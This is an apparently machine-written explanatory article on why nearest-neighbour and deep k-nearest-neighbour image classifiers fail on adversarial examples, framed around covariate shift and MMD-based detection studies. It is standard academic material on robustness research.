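# Covariate shift between clean and adversarial inputs, and why nearest-neighbour classifiers fail to track it

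## What are nearest-neighbour classifiers, adversarial examples and covariate shift?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by finding the most similar examples in a store of labelled ones and returning the label most of them have. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Covariate shift means that the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from those it learned from, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. In *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) argue that nearest-neighbour classifiers fail on adversarial examples because these lie further from the clean stored examples than ordinary test inputs do, and that the store should therefore include adversarial examples too.

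### Voting among neighbours

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised the nearest-neighbour rule in 1951, and it needs no training beyond storage. The stored labelled examples make up the *reference set*. To classify an input $x$, a *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* (kNN) measures the distance from $x$ to every reference point, keeps the $k$ closest and counts their labels:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{K_c(x)}{k}$$

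Here $K_c(x)$ is the number of those $k$ points that have label $c$, so the classifier returns the most common label among them. When $k$ is 1, the classifier (1-NN) returns the label of the closest point. Distance usually means Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points.

In this example, each picture has only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The reference set contains five such pictures, each labelled A or B. The table gives their distances from a test picture, (27, 20), and from the same picture with its first pixel two units brighter.

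| Reference picture | Label | Distance from (27, 20) | Distance from (29, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 20) | B | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| (20, 30) | A | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| (10, 10) | A | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| (50, 20) | B | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| (50, 40) | B | 30.5 | 29.0 |

With $k=3$, the neighbours of (27, 20) have the labels B, A and A, so the classifier predicts A with two thirds of the vote. 1-NN would predict B. Brightening the first pixel by two units changes the third neighbour from (10, 10) to (50, 20). The labels are then B, A and B, so the 3-NN prediction changes to B.

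The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts learning with memorisation, noting that a program that has only stored the label of every training image has no basis for labelling a new one. kNN also stores the training examples, but it assumes that inputs close together tend to share a label. As the reference set grows without limit, the error rate of 1-NN converges to at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve on the problem. But this guarantee requires test inputs and reference points to come from the same distribution. An unweighted vote also ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a neighbour at distance 300 counts as much as one at distance 3, and the classifier returns a label even when nothing in the reference set resembles the input.

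### Searching inside a network

Pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity. Two photographs of the same cat, taken a step apart, can differ in nearly every pixel. A nearest-neighbour search can instead compare vectors computed by a deep neural network. A network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new vector of numbers. The vector a layer computes from an input is that layer's *representation* of the input. In a network that recognises objects, the early layers typically respond to shapes and colours, later layers combine these into parts of objects, and the final layer outputs a class.

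Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed running kNN on the representations at every layer, and named the resulting classifier *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN). It starts from a network that has already finished its training. The user passes each training example through the network and stores its representation at each layer, along with its label. A test input then goes through the same network, and at each layer the classifier finds the stored representations closest to the input's own. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the score of class $c$ at layer $l$ is its share of the $K$ neighbours there, and the classifier adds these shares over a chosen set of layers $\mathcal L$:

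$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\frac{K_c^{\,l}(x)}{K}$$

Suppose there are two layers and $K=5$. At the earlier layer, four neighbours are pandas and one is a school bus; at the later layer, two are pandas and three are buses. Panda scores 4/5 + 2/5 = 6/5 and bus scores 1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5, so the classifier predicts panda. Giving each layer one vote would have produced a tie, so the size of each layer's majority matters.

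Papernot and McDaniel combined the layers differently. For each candidate label, they counted the neighbours across all layers that carry a different label, then computed the fraction of held-out calibration examples whose count was at least as high. They chose the label with the largest fraction. Given the same neighbours, the two rules pick the same label, except in ties, because the label with the fewest neighbours carrying other labels also has the largest summed share. The calibration adds a credibility score, which is low when few neighbours carry the chosen label. The two versions may use different neighbours, since Papernot and McDaniel searched by cosine similarity (based on the angle between two vectors) with 75 neighbours, whereas Wang and colleagues search by Euclidean distance.

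On ordinary inputs, the DkNN is almost as accurate as the network alone. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Papernot and McDaniel report 99.1% accuracy for the DkNN and 99.2% for the network.

### Small perturbations and how attackers find them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier err by adding a perturbation that people can hardly perceive. They searched for the perturbation that most increased the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could cause errors in a second network trained on a different subset of the data. The definition of an adversarial example has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, for which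 the network gives the wrong output.

One part of the definition escapes any formula. The altered picture must still deserve its original label, or the classifier has made no mistake. Researchers handle this with a *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$, a limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, which they set low enough that a person would see the same thing before and after. Size needs a norm, and two are common:

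$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly. They also distinguish *targeted* attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, from *untargeted* attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

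Wang and colleagues set $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 80 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), on a scale from 0 to 255. The MNIST budget is large, nearly a third of the range. The usual defence of large MNIST budgets is that each pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a budget equal to about 64.

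A budget of 8 is tiny per pixel, but a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and changing each by 8 moves the picture $8\sqrt{3072}\approx 443$ units in Euclidean distance. Small changes also add up in a network's output. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a linear score $w\cdot x$. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect of a fixed budget grows with the number of inputs.

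They turned the observation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) does the same in many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\Big)$$

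$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, which became a standard test of robustness.

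The loss in the formula is the network's loss. A count of neighbours changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. PGD in this form therefore attacks the network underneath a DkNN and affects the neighbour vote only indirectly.

*Standard accuracy* is the share of clean test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and *adversarial accuracy* is the share of attacked test inputs it labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is meaningful only for a stated attack and budget. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary network labelled 92.24% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.06% of images attacked with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8.

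The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated against it as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images, replaces the originals with the perturbed versions and takes an ordinary training step. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the network trained this way kept 31.62% adversarial accuracy, and its standard accuracy dropped to 85.56%.

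### Covariate shift

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training examples and $Q$ that of the test examples. Under covariate shift, the inputs follow different distributions while the relation between input and label holds still:

$$P(x)\neq Q(x),\qquad P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$$

"Covariate" is the statistical term for the input $x$. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) studies nearest-neighbour classification with two labels. It expresses the second condition as a single function $\eta(x)$ that gives the probability of label 1 under both distributions.

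*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an everyday example of covariate shift. Developers release a model that analyses coughs as a phone app. Coughs recorded on users' phones sound different from the recordings on which the model trained, although a given recording would still deserve the same label. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) separates covariate shift from label shift, a change in how common each label is, and from concept shift, a change in $P(y\mid x)$.

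Covariate shift can hurt a kNN classifier even though the correct labels stay the same, because the vote at $x$ depends on the reference points around $x$. If $P$ rarely produces points there, the nearest ones are far away and may be poor guides to the label at $x$. Kpotufe and Martinet build their theory on the intuition that training on data from $P$ works worst for $Q$ when $P$ fails to cover the regions where $Q$ puts much of its mass. A classic correction weights each training example by the ratio of the test density to the training density at that point. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, estimates this ratio directly from the two samples of inputs, assuming that the training density is above zero everywhere. Weighting can give an isolated reference point more influence, but it cannot add points to a region that has none.

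### The claim of 2021

That last limitation makes it natural to think of adding points. The argument of Wang and colleagues runs in three steps:

1. Adversarial perturbations widen the gap between test inputs and the clean examples of their original class. Measured from the clean training data, attacked test inputs therefore show a larger covariate shift than ordinary test inputs.
2. If all the neighbours come from clean training data, they misinform the vote, because they do not reflect the distribution of the attacked inputs.
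3. Adversarial examples should therefore join the reference set, so that the baseline becomes a combination of clean and adversarial data.

Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors (DAEkNN) adds adversarial training examples to the reference data of a deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) classifier.

The second step does not follow from the first alone, because an input can be far from the reference set and still get the right vote. In the two-pixel example, the picture (0, 0) lies 14.1 units from its nearest reference point, much further than (27, 20), and 3-NN still labels it A by two votes to one. The perturbation that flipped the vote moved the picture closer to its nearest reference point, from 3 units to 1. But it also moved the picture away from both reference pictures labelled A, which fits the first step if the relevant gap is between an input and its own class.

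It is also unclear in which space the covariate shift should appear. Wang and colleagues introduce it as a property of representations, but they don't name a space when they state their argument. A DkNN searches for neighbours among the representations at each layer, so their explanation works only if the shift appears there.

Whether it does is an empirical question, and they assert the first step without measuring it. They report accuracies but not the distances from attacked or ordinary test inputs to the training data, either in pixels or at any layer. They leave a theoretical analysis of the method to future work.

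## Do adversarial perturbations cause a covariate shift, and how large is it?

Wang and colleagues compare the shift from the clean training inputs $P$ to the clean test inputs $Q_{\text{clean}}$ with the shift from $P$ to the adversarial test inputs $Q_{\text{adv}}$. How these three distributions relate depends on whether one compares the images or their representations.

### The shift in pixels

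CIFAR-10's training and test sets come from a random split of one collection of images, so in pixel space $P$ and $Q_{\text{clean}}$ differ only by chance. An attack alters the test images but, by the definition of an adversarial example, leaves their true labels unchanged. If $P(y\mid x)$ stands for the label a person would give to image $x$, it is the same under all three distributions, and only the distribution of $x$ has changed. The perturbations therefore cause a covariate shift in pixel space. This definition relies on a person's judgement because the training data may contain nothing like the attacked image, in which case they don't determine its label.

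Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This is too quick, because classifiers also mislabel some ordinary test inputs. But accuracy figures give a firmer version of the argument. Let $E$ be the set of all images that a given network labels correctly. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Wang and colleagues' experiments, 92.24% of clean test images fall in $E$ and only 0.06% of attacked ones do. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set, so (treating the test-set percentages as exact):

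$$d_{\text{TV}}(Q_{\text{clean}},Q_{\text{adv}})\ \ge\ Q_{\text{clean}}(E)-Q_{\text{adv}}(E)\ =\ 0.9224-0.0006\ =\ 0.9218$$

The maximum is 1, which would mean no overlap at all. By this measure the shift is enormous.

The shift is small when measured by distance in pixel space, since the attack changed each pixel by at most 8 units out of 255. Two distributions can have almost no overlap and still lie close together, like two copies of a fine grid of points with one offset by half a cell. A nearest-neighbour vote depends on distances between inputs, so a total variation distance near 1 doesn't imply that an adversarial input's neighbours are far away or have the wrong label.

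### The shift in representations

Inside a network, even clean test inputs can be distributed differently from training inputs. Training fits the weights to the training examples, so the network's representations of those examples are not typical of its representations of new inputs. Suppose a network correctly labels every training image and 92% of clean test images. In its last layer, every training vector is on the correct side of the class boundaries, but 8% of the test vectors are not, so the pairs of vector and label can't follow the same distribution in the two sets. When applied to a deep layer, Wang and colleagues' claim is therefore that the adversarial shift is larger than a clean shift of unknown size.

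The condition on labels can also fail there, because a layer may compute nearly the same vector from two quite different pictures. If an attack moves pictures of cats to the region of a deep layer where pictures of dogs lie, the pictures still show cats, so a vector $h$ in that region no longer indicates a dog, and $P(y\mid h)$ has changed. The same perturbation can therefore cause a covariate shift in pixels and a different kind of shift at a deep layer.

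In an extreme case, an attack on a data set with equal numbers of cats and dogs would move every cat to where a dog was and every dog to where a cat was. The distribution of vectors at that layer would not change, so there would be no covariate shift there, but every neighbour vote would be wrong. The bound of 0.92 would still apply to the joint distribution of vector and label, at any layer from which the network computes its prediction. However, it doesn't separate the change in where the vectors are from the change in which labels belong to them.

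### Coverage gap and label conflict

These possibilities lead to two kinds of failure in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. Clean inputs of class A lie close to (0, 0), clean inputs of class B close to (1, 0), and the reference set contains many of each. An attacker perturbs inputs of class A. The table gives two places where the perturbed inputs might end up.

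| Attacked A inputs lie near | Distance to clean A points | Distance to clean B points | 1-NN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 1.03 | 0.51 | B |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | about 0 | B |

The classifier makes the same mistake in both cases, but near (0.9, 0.5) there are no reference points, so the vote comes from a cluster half a unit away. This is a *coverage gap*, where test inputs fall in a region with few or no reference points. Adding some attacked A examples to the reference set fixes it. New attacked inputs then have nearby neighbours labelled A, and clean B inputs keep their B neighbours because the added points are half a unit away.

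Near (1, 0), the attacked inputs fall among reference points with a different label, which is a *label conflict*. If the defender adds attacked A examples here, the neighbourhood becomes a mixture of A and B, and clean B inputs get fewer votes for B. If half of the inputs here are attacked As and half are clean Bs, and nothing in the representation distinguishes them, no rule that uses only the representation can label more than half of them correctly. Weighting the reference points by a density ratio doesn't help either, because the points near (1, 0) have the wrong label for the attacked inputs whatever their weight.

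Two distances would distinguish these failures in practice. For a test input with representation $h$ and true label $y$, and reference points $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, let

$$d_{\text{any}}(h)=\min_i\|h-h_i\|,\qquad d_{\text{own}}(h,y)=\min_{i:\,y_i=y}\|h-h_i\|$$

In a coverage gap, attacked inputs have a larger $d_{\text{any}}$ than clean ones. In a label conflict, $d_{\text{any}}$ stays at its usual size and only $d_{\text{own}}$ grows. Real attacks may produce both, in proportions that may vary between layers. Kpotufe and Martinet's theory of covariate shift uses a single number, the transfer exponent, to summarise how badly one distribution covers another. The theory assumes that the labels agree, so it deals only with coverage gaps.

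Wang and colleagues propose adding points, which suits a coverage gap. But the growing distance they describe, between attacked inputs and "the original benign class", corresponds to $d_{\text{own}}$, which also grows in a label conflict.

### A shift with no fixed target

In ordinary covariate shift, something outside the classifier determines the test distribution. Users' phones determine how recorded coughs sound, and retraining the model leaves the phones as they were. An adversarial distribution has no such independence. It consists of the inputs

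$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\delta(x;\,f,\,\text{attack},\,\epsilon)$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack, so $Q_{\text{adv}}$ changes whenever the defender retrains $f$, or the attacker picks another algorithm or budget. A collection of adversarial examples is a sample from one of many possible adversarial distributions. For the same reason, no single number can answer the question of how large the shift is. Any measurement holds for a named network, attack and budget, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from differences in these.

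### How two-sample tests work

Most of the direct measurements use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from a sample of each. It relies on a kernel, a function $k(u,v)$ that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(u,v)=\exp(-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $Q$, then

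$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the third is twice the average similarity across them. When $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

With a finite sample, the bandwidth $\sigma$ strongly affects whether MMD can detect a shift. In the simplest case, all of $P$ sits at one point and all of $Q$ at another, a distance $d$ away, so $\text{MMD}^2=2-2\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. This is 0.79 when $\sigma=d$ but 0.01 when $\sigma=10d$, which random variation between samples could easily hide.

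A two-sample test uses the MMD estimate to decide whether two samples come from different distributions. The tester computes the MMD between the samples, pools them, then repeatedly shuffles the pool, splits it into two new groups and recomputes the MMD. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the original value should look like one of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffled values at least as large as the original, and the tester usually declares a difference when it is below 0.05.

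### Three rounds of measurement

Grosse and colleagues applied this to MNIST in pixel space. They averaged the MMD over random sets of 1,000 images, using training images as the baseline. Their attacks included the fast gradient sign method, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels, and an attack on decision trees. The table gives some of their results, with pixel changes converted to a 0–255 scale.

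| Images compared with the training images | Change to each image | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a decision tree | about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| Clean test images | none | 0.105 |
| JSMA | about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
| Fast gradient sign, small budget | up to 18 per pixel | 0.281 |
| Mirrored test images | left and right swapped | 0.306 |
| Fast gradient sign, large budget | up to 70 per pixel | 0.603 |

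The MMD for clean test images is above zero because Grosse and colleagues used an estimator that is positive even for two samples from the same distribution. Relative to that baseline, the large-budget attack produces a clear shift, JSMA a slight one, and the decision-tree attack none. Mirroring the images, which is not an attack, produces a larger MMD than the small-budget attack, so the MMD is a poor measure of how much a change harms a classifier. Grosse and colleagues regarded these figures as a preliminary check and gave no measure of variation. They also perturbed training images rather than test images, so the table does not strictly include $Q_{\text{adv}}$, though this probably matters little in pixel space.

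They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given sample size only if all 200 repetitions of the test found a difference. For MNIST digits attacked with the large budget, 50 images were enough. JSMA on a neural network required 100, and for the decision-tree attack even 500 were too few. Clean test data passed as clean about 95% of the time, as expected with a threshold of 0.05. They also tested each class separately. For the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, 50 attacked digits were enough whether the comparison was with training images of the true class or of the class the network had predicted. The attacked digits therefore resembled neither class closely in pixels, which suggests that they lie in a gap in the training data rather than in a region where the two classes conflict.

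Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used the same approximation to the MMD but a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. With 100 images (apparently MNIST digits), the test detected no difference. On CIFAR-10, it detected none even with all 10,000 test images.

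The size of the perturbations is part of the explanation. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Carlini and Wagner's attack moved MNIST images an average Euclidean distance of 2.05, while Grosse and colleagues' large budget allows up to $0.275\times 28=7.7$. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average was 0.169 for an undefended network, about a tenth of the 1.74 that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows.

Another part may be due to MNIST itself. While examining a different detector, Carlini and Wagner noticed that the border pixels of clean MNIST images are nearly always exactly 0, while typical adversarial examples have slightly positive values there. Almost any change to the border would therefore make an image detectable, whether or not it affected the prediction. On CIFAR-10, which has no such empty border, the same detector showed no difference between clean and adversarial images.

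Wang and colleagues cite these experiments in their introduction to point out that the adversarial distribution does not always differ significantly from the clean one. This seems to conflict with their later claim that its covariate shift is larger, but a test can miss a difference that exists. In Carlini and Wagner's basic experiments, the attack succeeded on every image. The classifier was therefore right on over 90% of the clean images and none of the adversarial ones, which shows that the distributions differ. The tester couldn't use this gap because measuring accuracy requires true labels.

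Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, set out to explain the failure. They repeated the earlier test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and it failed again. The strength of Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore can't be the whole story. They identified three faults in the test:

- A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all differences between images alike, including the many that have nothing to do with the attack, so it would take a very large sample to reveal the relevant ones.
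- Nobody had tuned the bandwidth, which weakened the test further.
- Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are independent of one another, and adversarial examples may not be. An attacker can make several from one original, for instance. On a standard score of dependence, sets of adversarial images with a budget of 20 came out 13 to 14% higher than clean images. Dependence of this kind makes a test raise false alarms.

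Their remedy for the first fault was a kernel that also compares representations. If $\phi$ is the penultimate layer of a network that has trained on clean images, $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1, the new kernel is

$$k(u,v)=\big[(1-c)\,\kappa(\phi(u),\phi(v))+c\big]\,q(u,v)$$

Two images now count as similar only to the extent that their pixels are close, and they count as more similar if the network also represents them similarly. Gao and colleagues chose the values of $c$ and both bandwidths that made a difference easiest to detect on one part of the data, then ran the test on the rest. They replaced shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence. With sets of 500 images and a budget of 8, the new test had the highest detection rate of the tests they compared on all six attacks. It also worked when the representations came from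 a network other than the one attacked.

This shows that the two distributions differ in a way a practical test can detect. It is weaker evidence about how large the difference is, because Gao and colleagues tuned the test for sensitivity, and a sensitive enough test will detect a tiny difference in a large enough sample. An attacker can also influence the result. When Gao and colleagues ran an attack that tried to both fool the network and lower the test statistic, the test still detected the adversarial examples, but only 61.34% of them fooled the network, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack.

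*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) later used Gao and colleagues' estimator to go beyond detection, by training a denoiser to reduce the MMD between clean and adversarial inputs. It takes its features from the second-last layer of a classifier. *USAD* (2026) describes this as existing practice for MMD-based detectors, which do not work directly on raw pixels.

### From the size of the shift to its kind

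Gao and colleagues also measured the MMD between clean and attacked images at five depths of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and found that it was largest near the output. This comparison needs some care, because representations at different depths differ in scale and number of dimensions, which both affect the MMD. Still, the result is expected, since the effect of a small change in pixels has to grow somewhere on the way to the output.

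A large MMD at a deep layer could come from a coverage gap or a label conflict. In the two-coordinate example, attacked A inputs are far from clean A inputs in both cases. Gao and colleagues also plotted the penultimate layer in two dimensions, where clean images formed clusters by class and attacked images did not. This plot doesn't distinguish the two causes either, since attacked cats would stop forming a cluster whether they landed between the clean clusters (a coverage gap) or scattered over the clusters of dogs, frogs and trucks (a label conflict).

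An experiment by Carlini and Wagner bears on the question more directly. They were examining a detector that estimates how densely training examples surround an input in the last hidden layer. If the network predicts class $t$ for input $x$, and $X_t$ is the set of training examples with label $t$, the density score is

$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

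with $\phi$ now the last hidden layer. The detector flags an input as adversarial when the score is low. It therefore presupposes a coverage gap: attacked inputs should lie in sparse regions, even when one counts only the training examples of the class they now appear to belong to.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the adversarial example had a higher score than the original image in 80% of cases. Most attacked images were more densely surrounded by training examples of the wrong class than the originals were by training examples of their predicted class. This label conflict is evidence against the idea that attacked inputs lie further from the training data than ordinary test inputs do, at least at this layer and for this attack. They could still lie further from training examples of their own class.

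On MNIST, by contrast, the detector caught the adversarial examples, so they lay in sparser regions, as in a coverage gap. Carlini and Wagner then added the density score to the attacker's objective. The new attack evaded the detector, but the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice it. An attacker who knows what the defender measures can thus move inputs out of the gap and into regions where training examples of the wrong class are dense. Carlini and Wagner remark that the detector is in effect a k-nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a neural network's features, so the result may well carry over to other nearest-neighbour classifiers. However, the density score does not count the labels among the nearest neighbours, and it covers only one layer.

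### Clean and adversarial images as two domains

Training experiments provide a different kind of evidence. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They first used the older form of adversarial training, in which each batch contains clean images and their adversarial counterparts. The network reached 20.9% accuracy against a PGD attack of 2,000 steps with a budget of 16. When they removed the clean images and changed nothing else, it reached 39.2%.

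It is surprising that removing correctly labelled data helps so much. Xie and Yuille suspected that the cause was *batch normalisation*, a step in many networks that rescales each feature by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. This works well if all images in the batch come from one distribution. Suppose a batch is half clean and half adversarial, and a feature has variance 1 in both halves but mean 0 in the clean images and mean 2 in the adversarial ones. Over the whole batch, the feature has mean 1 and variance 2. After rescaling, clean images average −0.71 and adversarial ones +0.71, and neither group has the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that normalisation should give it.

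To test this, Xie and Yuille gave the network separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images but shared all the convolutional filters. With the adversarial layers, the network's accuracy under attack was 38.3%, almost as high as that of the network trained only on adversarial images. With the clean layers, it classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images. They also compared the two sets of layers on 20 randomly chosen features in one block of the network. The means and variances differed clearly, and both tended to be larger for adversarial images. They concluded that clean and adversarial images behave like two domains.

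This is good evidence that the shift exists inside networks of realistic size and has practical consequences. It also complements the MMD results, since a difference in the mean and variance of single features is about the simplest kind of shift. But Xie and Yuille recorded the statistics in a network that already had separate layers for the two kinds of image, and such a network may keep the two further apart than an ordinary one would. The means and variances also don't show where the adversarial images lie relative to clean images of other classes, so we can't use them to tell a gap from a conflict.

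### A measurement from 2026, and one that is missing

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how the shift varies across 48 small networks trained on MNIST. Three were trained normally and 45 adversarially, with three kinds of attack and five budgets. For each network, they took the penultimate-layer vectors of 1,000 clean test images and their attacked versions, and embedded them all in three dimensions. They then divided the average distance between an image and its attacked version by the typical distance between two clean images.

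Under the fast gradient sign method with the largest budget, this displacement was 0.414 for the ordinary networks, and their accuracy fell by 85.6 percentage points. So an attack can ruin a network's predictions while moving inputs less than half the typical distance between two clean images. Networks adversarially trained against the same attack had a displacement of 0.206 and lost 32.6 points. Adversarial training did not produce a larger displacement than ordinary training in any of the 45 combinations that Ismalej and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues had claimed, without measuring it, that an adversarially trained model narrows the gap between the representations of clean and adversarial examples.

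However, the displacement did not track accuracy closely. Under the fast gradient sign method, networks trained against a second $\ell_\infty$ attack still lost 72.1 points of accuracy, although their displacement was 0.300, well below the 0.414 of the ordinary networks.

Two attacks with the same nominal budget can differ greatly. The ordinary networks lost 23.2 points of accuracy to the fast gradient sign method but only 5.5 to the second attack, apparently averaged over budgets. The second attack is weaker because it scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the largest entry moves by the full $\epsilon$, and the others move less.

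Ismalej and colleagues also measured how often an attacked image's clean version was among its ten nearest clean images. For the networks trained against the second attack, this fraction, averaged over the three attacks, fell from 0.77 at the medium budget to 0.30 at the largest, where most attacked images had therefore left their original neighbourhood. The embedding links each image to its attacked version, which may draw the pairs together and make the displacement look smaller than it is. The networks were also very small by current standards, and the attacks took a single step.

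All of these experiments on representations either compare attacked inputs with clean ones or score their density within one class. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no layer-by-layer comparison of training, clean test and adversarial test inputs, which is needed to test Wang and colleagues' claim. It would not be hard to compute $d_{\text{any}}$ and $d_{\text{own}}$ at each layer for clean and attacked test inputs, with the training examples as the reference set. A rise in $d_{\text{any}}$ under attack would support their explanation. If only $d_{\text{own}}$ rose, the attacked inputs would have plenty of training examples nearby, but with the wrong labels.

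## Why do clean neighbours give the wrong label inside a neural network?

In experiments on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), where the reference examples are all clean, an attacked image's neighbours mostly have the right label at the first layer but mostly have a wrong one by the last. The experiments don't measure the distances from attacked inputs to the training data.

### The hope that neighbours would expose an attack

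Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that an attacked image begins in the right class, since its pixels hardly differ from the original's. If the network mislabels it, some layer must have moved its representation towards a wrong class, and a neighbour search at every layer should reveal the move. To avoid this, an attacker would have to make the image resemble training examples of the wrong class at every layer, including the first ones, which respond to simple visual features. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to require changes large enough to alter what the picture shows.

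Their credibility score puts a number on the agreement between layers. It comes from the same comparison with calibration examples that picks the label. If $\alpha(x,j)$ is the number of neighbours of $x$ whose label is not $j$, and $A$ contains the calibration examples' counts for their true labels (750 of them for MNIST), the score of label $j$ is

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{a\in A: a\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

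The credibility is the score of the winning label.

In the earlier example of the panda and the school bus, four of the ten neighbours disagree with "panda" and six disagree with "bus". Suppose that for ten clean calibration examples, the numbers of neighbours that disagree with the true label are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Two of these numbers are at least 4, so panda scores 0.2, and one is at least 6, so bus scores 0.1. The classifier predicts panda with a credibility of 0.2, which means that only a fifth of the calibration examples had at least four disagreeing neighbours.

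The credibility score worked well on inputs that belonged to no class. When Papernot and McDaniel gave their MNIST classifier pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's output probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%. They then tried the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD) and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives the accuracy on attacked images.

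| Data | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST digits | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST digits | Carlini and Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | Fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
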